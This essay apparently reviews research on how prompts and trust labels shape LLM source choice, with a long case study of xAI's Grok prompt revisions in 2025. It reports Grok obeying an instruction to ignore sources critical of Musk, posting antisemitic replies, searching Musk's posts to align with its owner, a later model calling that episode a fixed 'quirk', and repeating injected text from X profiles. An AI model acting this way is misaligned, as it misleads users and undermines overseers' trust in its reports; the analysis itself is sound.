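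Some preferences have nothing to do with reliability. Khan and colleagues found that models often treated an outlet differently depending on whether its description gave its age in years or its founding year, though the information was the same. A ranking that is right on average can also be wrong in a particular case. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but point out that lobbying can capture an institution, and that people from marginalised groups may be more credible than the official view on matters that affect them.

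The political tilt is the hardest case to judge. A source-swap test shows that a name influenced the choice, but not whether the influence was deserved. Models might favour left-leaning outlets because of the outlets' politics, because those outlets have earned a reputation for accuracy, or because the training text praises them more than they merit. The same difficulty arises with content. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025), which had models choose between articles they had written from different political perspectives, acknowledges that one side's articles may have appeared less biased. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a record of how often each outlet's reports proved correct, but the AllSides labels used in both news studies rate political leaning, not accuracy.

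## How much does an instruction change what a model cites and believes?

The Icelandic test measured what an instruction can change on the live web. Einarsson and colleagues ran the same questions through the same model and search service twice, once with a prompt section on choosing sources, which included a list of preferred domains, and once without that section. The prompts were otherwise identical. The model returned its citations as a separate list, and software followed each link to its final page and checked whether the site was one of the preferred domains. Some requests failed, which left 275 answers with the section and 274 without.

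List compliance, the share of citations that go to listed domains, was 21% of 1,183 citations with the list and 12% of 1,330 without it. The model also cited fewer pages overall when it had the list. Listed citations rose from about 0.6 to 0.9 per answer, and unlisted ones fell from about 4.3 to 3.4. Most of the increase in compliance came from citing more listed pages, and the rest came from citing fewer unlisted ones.

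The list may account for only part of the nine-point difference, because the section that the researchers removed also steered the model away from certain kinds of source, such as blogs and advocacy groups' websites.

### Compliance and trustworthiness

Higher compliance doesn't necessarily mean better sources. The researchers deliberately left Evrópuvefur's own vetted articles off the list, so citing one would have counted as non-compliant. The 50 citations in each run to RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, also counted as non-compliant. English Wikipedia was on the list, though only "for orientation", so citing it counted as compliant even where the prompt asked for a primary source. Nobody reviewed the pages cited in this test, so we can't tell whether the list led to more trustworthy citations.

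With the list in the prompt, citations to two mainstream news outlets fell, from 121 to 107 for Vísir and from 64 to 51 for mbl.is. Neither site's main domain was on the list. Citations to Útvarp Saga, the outlet that drew the most complaints in the separate expert review, stayed at 10. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the instruction displaced some citations to mainstream outlets without reducing those to Útvarp Saga.

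Compliance also depends on the search results, because a model can cite only the pages the search returns. If two of ten returned pages come from listed sites and the answer needs five citations, a model that follows the instruction perfectly will still reach only 40% compliance. The Icelandic list consisted largely of EU bodies, governments, statistics offices and international organisations, but 83 of the 287 questions were about positions in Iceland's public debate, on which such bodies probably publish little.

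Einarsson and colleagues reported what the model cited but not what the search returned, so their figures don't show whether the model ignored listed pages or the search never found them. The model wrote its own queries and could have named the listed institutions in them, but the prompt didn't ask it to. An operator can find out which problem they have by logging the search results and counting how many of the listed pages in them the model cited.

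### Asking a model to ignore something

In the other experiments, the researchers gave the model its sources directly, so a failed search can't explain a weak effect.

In their test with real news articles, Khan and colleagues had models choose one of three reports on the same event. They then told the models to set aside preconceived notions about news sources and consider only the quality of the article, such as whether it gave a well-rounded view and supported its claims with evidence. If this had worked, the models' choices should have moved towards those they made when the outlet names were hidden. The instruction did little to reduce the tilt towards left-leaning and centrist outlets, and sometimes increased it.

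One possible reason is that a model can rely on an outlet's name while still judging "quality" as asked. If it associates the name with careful reporting, it may treat the name as evidence that the article is well supported. Removing the name from the input prevents this.

Schuster and colleagues tested two additions to the prompt to counter repetition bias, which had led models to believe a social media claim over a government one when the social media claim appeared twice. The shorter addition told the model to identify which sources supported each answer and assess their credibility before deciding. The longer one added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". Both moved models back towards the government's claim, but usually did not fully restore the preferences models had when each claim appeared once. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, a fairly large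 model from 2024.

The longer prompt was only slightly more effective than the shorter one, so the sentence about repetition seems to have added little once the model was already weighing credibility. Schuster and colleagues didn't test that sentence alone, and it might have more effect that way. When they combined the credibility prompt with training, the shift caused by repetition in Gemma 3 4B fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points, but we can't credit that drop to the prompt alone.

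### Supplying a preference instead

Song and colleagues compared telling agents to drop an assumption with telling them to adopt the opposite one. As in their test with missing prices, agents chose between equally suitable products from a favoured and a disfavoured shop, and had to guess which shop would be cheap.

The researchers tried two system prompts. The first said the web address had "no relation whatsoever to the product's price". The second named the disfavoured shop and said it usually sold cheap products. The table shows how often each model chose the favoured shop's product.

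| Model | No instruction | Address says nothing about price | Disfavoured shop is usually cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

The first prompt changed the preference for the favoured shop by at most 1.3 points, and in two models it increased it. The second reduced the preference in every model, by 7.4 to 22.5 points, but only GPT-5.4 nano ended near an even split. The other four still chose the favoured shop about three quarters of the time or more, although the system prompt had given them a reason to choose its rival.

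Both prompts addressed only price, and not the quality or reliable delivery that a shop's name can also suggest, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But only the second prompt named the disfavoured shop, and some of its effect might come from drawing attention to that shop. The researchers didn't test a prompt that named the shop without praising it.

A second experiment by Khan and colleagues fits the same pattern. They asked models to choose among Amazon sellers offering the same product, and in some runs added a short instruction to choose on price or on delivery speed. With the price instruction, GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model from 2025, chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. With the speed instruction, it chose the fastest seller 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%. Price also affected its choices less when it was told to prioritise speed.

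The experiment with Amazon sellers shows that a short instruction can change which facts a model uses, but not that it can reverse a strong preference for a source. Price and delivery time are stated in the listing, whereas a model learns an outlet's reputation in training. Most Amazon sellers are also little known, so the model probably had no strong preference among them for the instruction to overcome.

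Together, the results suggest that telling a model what to prefer works better than telling it to have no preference. I find this plausible.

A model must still choose between two equally good items, and an instruction to ignore the source gives it no other basis for choosing. A model may also be unable to tell how much a source's name has influenced it, since its stated preferences often differ from its behaviour. None of these experiments tested either explanation directly.

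The Icelandic list also supplied a preference but had only a modest effect, so supplying one is not enough when the search may not return suitable pages. The operator also has to know the model's bias and say something true, whereas Song and colleagues' second prompt called a shop cheap whether or not it was. For the tram question, an operator could write "To establish whether something happened, prefer reports published afterwards", which gives the model a usable criterion without asserting anything false. No experiment here tested a wording like that.

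### Instructions that work too broadly

An instruction that does change what a model believes can also change beliefs that should have stayed the same. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed models a workplace chat in which four sources estimated a figure, such as the share of customers a company had kept. One source disagreed with the rest and supported its estimate with statistics that were sometimes impossible, such as a margin of error far too narrow for a sample of 2,400. The researchers scored the model's own estimate from 0, if it matched the average of the other sources, to 1, if it matched the dissenting source.

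Without special instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.67 when the statistics were impossible and 0.68 when they were valid. It had the ability to spot the impossible margin of error but didn't use it, since it caught the error every time when it reviewed that claim alone. Telling models to "think carefully and critically evaluate all sources" made no meaningful difference. Telling them to check whether each source's statistics were consistent lowered Opus 4.5's score by 0.24 for impossible statistics and 0.05 for valid ones. The same instruction lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 0.15 and 0.17, so that model became about equally sceptical of good and bad evidence.

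Pradhan and Goley's conclusion that no prompt made any model selective seems slightly too strong given their own figures. Opus 4.5's trust in the impossible statistics fell much more than its trust in the valid ones, and so did GPT-5.4's when the prompt listed the exact errors to look for (a drop of 0.22 against 0.04). But an operator would rarely know the exact errors in advance, and both models still lost some trust in valid evidence.

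### Accepting false claims from trusted sources

Operators can also attach a reliability rating to each source. Several experiments from 2026 show that models respond to such ratings, including when the source is wrong.

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports a test with multiple-choice questions in which a source suggested a wrong answer. The prompt described the source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. A Gemma model adopted the wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the source was described as 20% reliable, 8.8% at 50% and 58.6% at 90%. The rates for a Claude model were 2.6%, 2.1% and 20.3%. GPT-5.4's rate changed comparatively little.

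It is tempting to call this gullibility, but following a source that is right 90% of the time is often sensible. Suppose the model thinks its own answer has probability p of being right, and the source is right with probability r. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the model should switch to the source's answer when

p × (1 − r) < (1 − p) × r

which simplifies to r > p. A model that is 80% sure should therefore give way to a source that is 90% reliable, since the two sides are 0.08 and 0.18. It should not give way to a source that is 50% reliable. To decide whether Gemma deferred too much, we would need to know how confident it was on each question, and the test didn't measure that. What the test does show is that an operator's mistaken rating can lead a model into errors even if the model uses the rating reasonably.

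*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) also reports that models followed the same false claim more often when its source was described as more accurate. An apparently credible outside source swayed them far more often than the user's belief did, and claims presented as the official result of a lookup tool were particularly influential. This could matter for search-grounded assistants because their search results also arrive through a tool, though a page of search results is not an official answer.

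Knowing the right answer only partly protects a model from misleading text. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts, then added misleading text. Accuracy fell further when the text came from a blog, an academic paper or a well-known news outlet than when it came from a less authoritative source. The study tested open-weight models from 2024 and 2025.

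### Rejecting true claims from distrusted sources

*Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) reports the most detailed test of trust labels. The researchers gave models 1,584 claims to check, with evidence passages labelled as high, medium, low or unknown trust. For each claim, the model decided whether the evidence supported it, refuted it or was insufficient, stated its confidence, and indicated whether to search for more evidence. The researchers then swapped the high and low labels, left every passage and source name unchanged, and asked again.

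The researchers think the labels should affect the model's confidence and its tendency to search, while the evidence should determine the verdict. Confidence and searching changed in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons, but the verdicts changed too. Among cases where the model was at least 70% confident before or after the label swap, Qwen3 models changed their verdict 4% to 23% of the time, depending on the model, the data and the prompt. Veri-R1, a small model trained specifically for fact-checking, changed its verdict 16% to 50% of the time.

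Trust labels changed the verdicts of a small Qwen3 model that the researchers had trained. One claim was that ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, had removed thousands of gang members, and the evidence was two passages from the agency's website with figures of 5,396 and 5,872. The model correctly found the claim supported, with 95% confidence, when the passages were labelled high trust, but found the evidence insufficient when they were labelled low trust. Another claim, which was false, was that nobody had practised social distancing at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis. The model accepted it when a contradicting passage from Facebook was labelled low trust and rejected it when the label was changed to high trust.

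Most of the changes were like the first example, with the model moving to or from "insufficient evidence". Su and colleagues acknowledge that a system could reasonably decline to reach a verdict when all its sources are unreliable. Switches between "supported" and "refuted", which made up 13% to 40% of the changes in the main test, are harder to defend. They argue that nothing could justify such a reversal when the swap lowers every high-trust source at once. I think this goes a little too far, because some sets of sources could also include medium or unknown ones, which become relatively more trustworthy when the others drop to low. That could be a reason to change the verdict if the sources conflict.

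Su and colleagues also stated their rule in the prompt. The rate of changed verdicts was higher with the rule in 14 of 15 same-model comparisons. For the small trained Qwen3 model, it rose from 8.9% to 20.0% in the main test. However, the prompt also included advice to search further rather than commit to a verdict when the model had only low-trust evidence. Moves to or from "insufficient evidence" accounted for 18.6 of the 20.0 points. Outright reversals seem to have fallen slightly, from about 2% of cases to 1.4%. The prompt therefore made the model more cautious about distrusted sources, roughly as instructed, but did not keep the verdict independent of the labels.

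Training can make a model more sensitive to trust labels even when it isn't rewarded for following them. Su and colleagues trained the larger of their two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion parameters, to reach correct verdicts, using a reward that did not involve trust labels. The share of its verdicts that changed when the labels were swapped rose from 10.5% to 15.0%. They then trained on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the swapped ones, while keeping the correct verdict the same. In the 4-billion-parameter model, this reduced changed verdicts by 7% to 35% in four of six settings without lowering accuracy. It had no detectable effect in the larger model.

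## What happened when Grok was told to distrust the press?

Controlled tests can isolate the effect of an instruction, but they don't show what happens when an operator keeps rewriting one in a live product, as xAI did with Grok in 2025. The case is unusually well documented because Grok replies to users in public on X, the social network Musk also owns, and because xAI published some of Grok's prompts.

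At the start of that year, Marina Adami of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism asked Grok-2 about the coming German elections. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the "overwhelming majority of sources" it cited were official websites or mainstream, nonpartisan news organisations.

### Two changes that xAI disowned

In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, users asked it who spread the most misinformation and found, in the reasoning it displayed, an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change, as Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025). Babuschkin said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made it without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reverted it once people pointed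 it out.

This instruction removed the evidence for one conclusion and kept the evidence against it. Even a perfect judge of the remaining sources could have reached the wrong answer, so following the instruction carefully would not have improved Grok's answer.

The next incident came in May, when Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. On 15 May xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt, according to Czopek's chronology, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It did not publish the modified prompt, which Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, had wanted to analyse.

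The Verge reported in *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* that the newly published prompts already described Grok as "extremely skeptical" and told it not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. This is milder than the February instruction, since a model can follow it and still rely on a newspaper's reporting after checking it.

In the same week, Grok attributed the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust to "mainstream sources" and wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure "without primary evidence". It looks very much as if Grok over-applied a general rule of scepticism to one of the best-documented facts of the twentieth century. The similar wording doesn't prove this, though, especially as somebody had tampered with the prompt only days before.

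### July 2025

In June, Grok told a user that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly". Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. He also asked X users for training material that was "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Czopek found falsehoods among the replies, such as a claim that exposure to second-hand smoke isn't real.

Musk announced on Friday 4 July that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". xAI added new lines to the published prompt at 7:01 pm Eastern time on Sunday 6 July, according to another Verge article, *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. One was the instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased. Another was not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as the claims were well substantiated.

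Users soon complained of a shift to the right. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes one example in which Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The instruction about the media did nothing to discourage this, because a think tank isn't obviously "the media", even though it also publishes subjective viewpoints.

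On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames, named Hitler as the person to deal with them, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI temporarily took it offline and seems to have removed the line about politically incorrect claims from Grok 3's prompt. The next day xAI released Grok 4, whose prompt contained both that line and the one about the media.

xAI reworded the prompt again within a week, telling Grok on 11 July to be more independent and not to trust secondary sources blindly. A third-party copy of Grok 4's prompt, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), extends the presumption of bias to viewpoints from "media and X users". It also requires politically incorrect claims to rest on "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". Before X users were added, the wording had cast doubt on a newspaper columnist's opinion but not on the same opinion from an anonymous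 account. On 15 July xAI went back to an earlier prompt for Grok on X, which again permitted politically incorrect answers.

### The test of 41 questions

The New York Times measured how these revisions affected Grok's politics. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, through the API, the interface for developers. They supplied the system prompts xAI had used at different dates between May and July, as described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. This design is sensible because it let them compare old and new prompts without relying on old screenshots. To the extent that the underlying model stayed the same, the prompts explain the differences in its answers.

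By the 11 July version, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. At most six or seven answers had not moved. The Decoder describes Grok as "still" leaning left on social topics, but the Times, quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), reported that those answers had moved.

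The shift was also uneven. Just after the antisemitic posts, an update moved the answers considerably to the left, and xAI reversed this within days, according to heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*. Grok said on 8 July that there were "potentially infinite" genders, but on 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

Grok's answer to whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 changed with its prompt. With the 16 May prompt, it declined to answer "without neutral statistics". With the 6 July prompt, it said data suggested the left was associated with more violent incidents. The question was the same, and the new prompt supplied no statistics. xAI had asked for well-substantiated claims, but in this case the revision seems to have lowered the amount of evidence Grok needed to make a claim.

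The Times also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that the instructions caused much of the slant in the public version.

The Times test is weaker evidence about the effect of telling Grok to distrust the press. Its questions asked for political judgements and did not measure which sources Grok treated as reliable. xAI also changed several lines between versions, and the Times replayed whole prompts, so the test can't isolate the effect of the media line. The permission to be politically incorrect is at least as plausible a cause of the rightward shift. The brief move to the left came at about the time xAI removed that permission from Grok 3, which fits this explanation, though other lines may have changed too.

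The leftward movement on social issues is harder to explain. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times that Grok is "not that easy to control", as eWeek reports in *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers*. He pointed out that Grok still criticised Musk every day.

### Did the media line cause the antisemitic posts?

xAI added the line telling Grok to distrust the press on 6 July, and the worst posts appeared on 8 July, so it was natural to suspect that the line had caused them. Willison initially guessed that the cause was this line and the one about politically incorrect claims.

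xAI's own investigation pointed elsewhere. The company ran ablations, which are tests that remove or alter one part of a system to see whether a behaviour persists. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, it blamed three lines in the prompt:

- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok should understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response.
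- Grok should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post already contained.

None of these instructions is about the media. According to xAI, they led Grok to set aside its values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever a user or thread was already expressing, including hate speech. This fits the posts reasonably well. For example, Grok named Hitler after a user asked which twentieth-century figure would be best suited to deal with the supposed problem. Musk gave a similar explanation on 9 July, saying Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

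Willison added a correction to his post on 12 July, after xAI's statement. But the statement doesn't rule out that the media line also contributed, because an ablation can show that three lines contributed to a behaviour without showing that a fourth did not. It also doesn't give rates of the behaviour with and without each line. Nobody outside xAI could easily repeat the ablation, because the line about offending people was missing from the published prompts. eWeek's account of the July incident is somewhat confusing because it mentions a rogue employee. xAI had blamed unapproved changes for the February and May incidents, but in July it blamed the prompt's wording.

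The timing of an earlier incident is also evidence against the media line being the main cause. Grok repeated antisemitic stereotypes about Hollywood after Musk's announcement on Friday but before xAI published the new lines on Sunday evening. Either xAI was using instructions it had not yet published, or Grok could produce such posts without them. That same weekend, Grok also blamed deaths in the Texas floods on Trump's and Musk's cuts to the weather services, which would be surprising if the instruction simply pushed it to the right.

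The programmer Ian Bicking objected to blaming any prompt. He argued that a small change to the system prompt can't push other models into Nazism, so the question is why it could do so to Grok. On this view, the three lines triggered the posts, but Grok's training had left it susceptible to them. Willison called the point astute. Bicking's argument is compatible with xAI's findings, since removing lines from a prompt doesn't test the underlying model.

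### Grok 4 looked up its owner

In July 2025, Grok consulted Elon Musk's views before answering a political question, although no published instruction called for this. On 10 July the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked the new Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict. The interface showed "Considering Elon Musk's views". Grok went through 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages and answered "Israel", according to Gizmodo's *Researchers find Grok 4 checking Elon Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions*.

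Willison got the same result on his first attempt. As he recounts in *Grok* (2025), the displayed reasoning included a search of X restricted to Musk's account and a comment that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". He then asked Grok for its system prompt and its search tool's instructions, and neither mentioned Musk. The prompt told Grok to search for sources representing all parties to a controversy, which is nearly the opposite of searching only Musk's posts.

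Grok also looked for Musk's views on abortion and immigration, but not when a user asked about the best type of mango. In Agence France-Presse's own tests, published by SpaceDaily, Grok answered a question about the New York mayoral election by studying the polls and then searching Musk's posts. It found nothing about the election, but noted that one candidate's proposals "could conflict with Elon's vision". In most of the agency's tests, Grok did not cite Musk.

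Results also varied between runs of the same question. One user saw Grok search for its own earlier statements instead and answer "Palestine". When Willison changed "Who do you support" to "Who should one support", Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides' arguments.

Willison's best guess was that Grok searched for Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. A comment in Grok's reasoning, quoted in Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*, nearly confirms this: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered." On 15 July, xAI gave much the same explanation, saying that Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company".

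Someone who had read only the prompt would have expected Grok to search a wide range of sources. People learned of the searches because the interface displayed them. Asking Grok wouldn't have helped much. Its reply to Agence France-Presse, that its programming contained no instruction to consult Musk, matched the published prompt but would have reassured a user who had good reason to worry.

xAI's response suggests that it too located the cause in the model. On 13 July it added a comment to the prompt explaining that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that a fix to the underlying model was in the works, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Two days later it told Grok that responses must come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. An instruction to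 disregard a source had little effect in the experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Song and colleagues, so the promised change to the model was probably the more important of the two.

### The case for and against

xAI's stated aim is an assistant that is "maximally truth-seeking" and politically neutral. Musk thinks the press is an obstacle to this. Besides his complaint about legacy media, he criticised Grok for relying on *Rolling Stone* and Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, and he has called Wikipedia "an extension of legacy media propaganda", as quoted in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026). The company still argued this way in 2026, when a spokesperson told Fox News that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence" and gave "evidence-based answers".

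Part of this case is reasonable. Tests by Khan and colleagues and by Dai and colleagues found a tilt towards left-leaning outlets' names, so an operator who wants neutral answers has a real bias to correct. Opinion columns are also poor evidence for facts, and consulting several parties to a dispute is good practice.

However, the instruction was a poor correction. It did not distinguish between outlets with good and bad records, and it told Grok to presume bias without checking for it. It also applied to the press before anyone else. Musk's complaint in June was a weak basis for the change, since several studies supported the claim about right-wing violence that he had complained about.

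Critics were more worried about motive and power. Users quoted in VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* thought the February instruction protected the reputations of Musk and his political ally. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) described the searches for Musk's opinions as more revealing than the antisemitic posts. Patrick Murphy, who heads an AI company and is a former Biden appointee, told Fortune that a tool like Grok could sway public opinion or help mobilise voters.

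It is unclear how far Musk directed the changes himself, but in one case Grok's answer changed soon after he complained about it. A user asked Grok what the greatest threat to Western civilisation was, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would fix that by morning, and Grok then answered "low fertility rates", a concern he has long voiced, according to WUSF (2025).

xAI's best defence was its openness. Babuschkin said in February that "the system is working as it should" because users could see the prompt, and the events support him: users found a bad instruction and xAI removed it. He also wrote that "users should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do", though he later deleted the post. Few of xAI's competitors published anything comparable at the time.

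The line missing from the published prompts in July weakened this defence. Willison argued that xAI should publish each prompt automatically when it goes into use, because the company's manual process was clearly inadequate. Automatic publication would have exposed the missing line, but not the searches for Musk's views.

### Grok in 2026

Public records don't show whether xAI still tells Grok to distrust the press, as it did in July 2025, because the company has released new models since it last updated its prompt repository. One of them is Grok 4.7. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) lists user comments on it from September 2026.

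Measurements of Grok's citations suggest that it kept using the press. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that Grok 4 attributed 28.5% of its answers to BBC articles, the highest rate of any model tested, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5 and none for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The gap probably reflects access rather than trust, because the BBC restricts automated access to its site and a company that respects the restriction will cite it less. In real conversations collected for *ShareChat* (2025), Grok cited posts on X most often, followed by Wikipedia and then by major outlets including the BBC, the *Guardian* and the *New York Times*.

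These figures are consistent with the July instruction, which cast doubt on viewpoints in the media but not on factual reports. They don't show the instruction's effect, because that would require asking the same questions with and without it, as in the Icelandic test.

In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok. It gives a better idea of which sources Grok uses when it has more freedom. *What did Elon change?* (2025) counted about 40,000 more citations to X on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. It also found that Grokipedia cited InfoWars, a site known for conspiracy theories, without any warning about its reliability. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, four language models rated articles about politicians for neutrality, and the bias was most favourable to politicians on the economic right.

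*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) gives an example of how the slant can enter a plain statement of fact. Wikipedia neutrally reports that Ohio's governor signed an abortion law, while Grokipedia first calls him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". According to the study, AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, so its choice of sources can affect assistants that xAI doesn't control. However, Grokipedia is a separate product from Grok, and its slant may not come from an instruction about the press.

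The most careful recent measurement concerns Grok's deference to its maker. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. They asked for comments in 25 ways and had other models score how favourable the replies were. They then estimated each company's partiality, or how much more favourably its models discussed its own controversies than those of other companies, after allowing for differences between models, stories, questions and judges. A score of 1 would mean entirely favourable replies about the models' own company and entirely unfavourable ones about the rest.

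xAI's models scored 0.148, the highest of the seven. DeepSeek's scored 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036, while Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no significant effect. A score of 0.148 may look small, but a usable model could hardly approach 1. The researchers can't tell whether the companies intended the bias, caused it by accident in training, or neither.

One of the stories was about Grok's searches for Musk's posts. When asked whether a user should change their behaviour towards xAI because of it, Grok 4.3 replied "No changes needed" and called the episode a "transient reasoning quirk" that xAI had detected and fixed, although it was users who had detected it. Finke and Casper picked this reply because it was unusually favourable. They also found that the newest model from each of the four companies whose models showed partiality was the least partial, which could reflect real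 improvement, a growing ability to recognise tests, or chance.

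## What goes wrong when answers rest on unmoderated social posts?

In the conversations collected for *ShareChat*, Grok cited posts on X more often than any other source. Assistants have good reason to use social posts, which can appear within minutes of an event, often from somebody who was there. In the tram example, the best early evidence of the opening might be a passenger's photo from 28 June, posted hours before the newspaper's report. On forums such as Reddit, owners of a discontinued dishwasher discuss faults that no journalist would write about. Asking Grok is also convenient because, as Alt News' *You know nothing, Grok* points out, users can tag it under a post and get an answer without leaving X.

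Usually nobody checks a social post before it appears. A newspaper has an editor, a legal address and usually a corrections page, while an X user may be anonymous, may have copied the claim from somebody else, and can delete the post without explanation. Reddit's volunteer moderators remove some posts and X attaches notes to some posts on its own site, but mostly after people have read them.

It can even be unclear who wrote a post. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, Grok said in one reply that the account Daily Iran Military was official and in another that it was unofficial, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). The account had a blue checkmark, which once indicated that X had verified an account but now comes with a paid subscription.

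Most of the evidence below concerns X, where Grok's replies are public. It is much less clear how often Reddit threads mislead assistants.

### How a false post becomes an answer

A false post can reach millions of people before anyone corrects it. In June 2025 an X user posted an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, supposedly Tel Aviv's, which drew more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under the post 353 times, and DFRLab compared Grok's 312 replies. Before a correction appeared under the post, 31% of the replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute.

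Apart from the missing correction, Grok also misread the video, reporting text that said "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" when the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. It made a similar mistake with an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings, this time relying on accurate reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those reports made an Iranian strike on the city plausible, but they were not evidence that the video was real. An instruction to prefer reputable outlets would probably not have prevented this error.

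Reposts can also look like agreement between independent witnesses. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each witness gets such things right 60% of the time. If ten independent witnesses all support the claim, the probability that it is true is

0.6¹⁰ ÷ (0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰) ≈ 98%

If one post makes a claim 60% likely to be true, nine reposts of it leave the probability at 60%. A model with repetition bias will tend to treat the reposts as further evidence.

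NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sites, tested 11 chatbots on false claims that spread in June 2025, and 40% of responses contained a false claim or gave no answer. NewsGuard blamed repetition and virality at a time when accurate reports were scarce, but the test can't separate their effects. The failure rate was lower in July, and NewsGuard suggested in its *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) that this may have been because there was less breaking news.

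Assistants can mistake jokes for fact because a search result may not include the context that shows somebody is joking. The BBC found that assistants frequently fail to tell satire from regular news, according to TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong*. In July 2025, Grok 4 also mistook a joke for fact when users asked for its surname. It searched the internet and sometimes answered "MechaHitler", which had become a meme after Grok used the name for itself.

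Grok doesn't always repeat jokes as fact. In June 2025 an X user claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. The same user had earlier posted the claim as an April Fools' joke. DFRLab examined more than 170 of Grok's replies, which consistently said that Grok couldn't verify the claim.

Finally, a model may treat text on a social network as an instruction. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Grok repeated inflammatory text from user profiles, including false accusations against Musk, and blamed a "prompt-injection glitch". The risk is high when a model searches X because anyone can post there. In February 2025, Willison called X "one of the most hostile environments I could imagine" for such attacks.

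### Grok's search for itself

The surname problem was a feedback loop. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that the update behind Grok's antisemitic posts was active for only 16 hours. But other people's posts and articles about the episode stayed online, where Grok 4 could find them. When Grok 4 repeated the name, users could quote its answer, and later searches could find those quotes too.

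Much of this material was accurate, since Grok had called itself MechaHitler. Grok 4 mistakenly treated something Grok had once said as a fact about its name. Preferring better sources might not have helped, because a careful newspaper article about the episode would also have contained the name.

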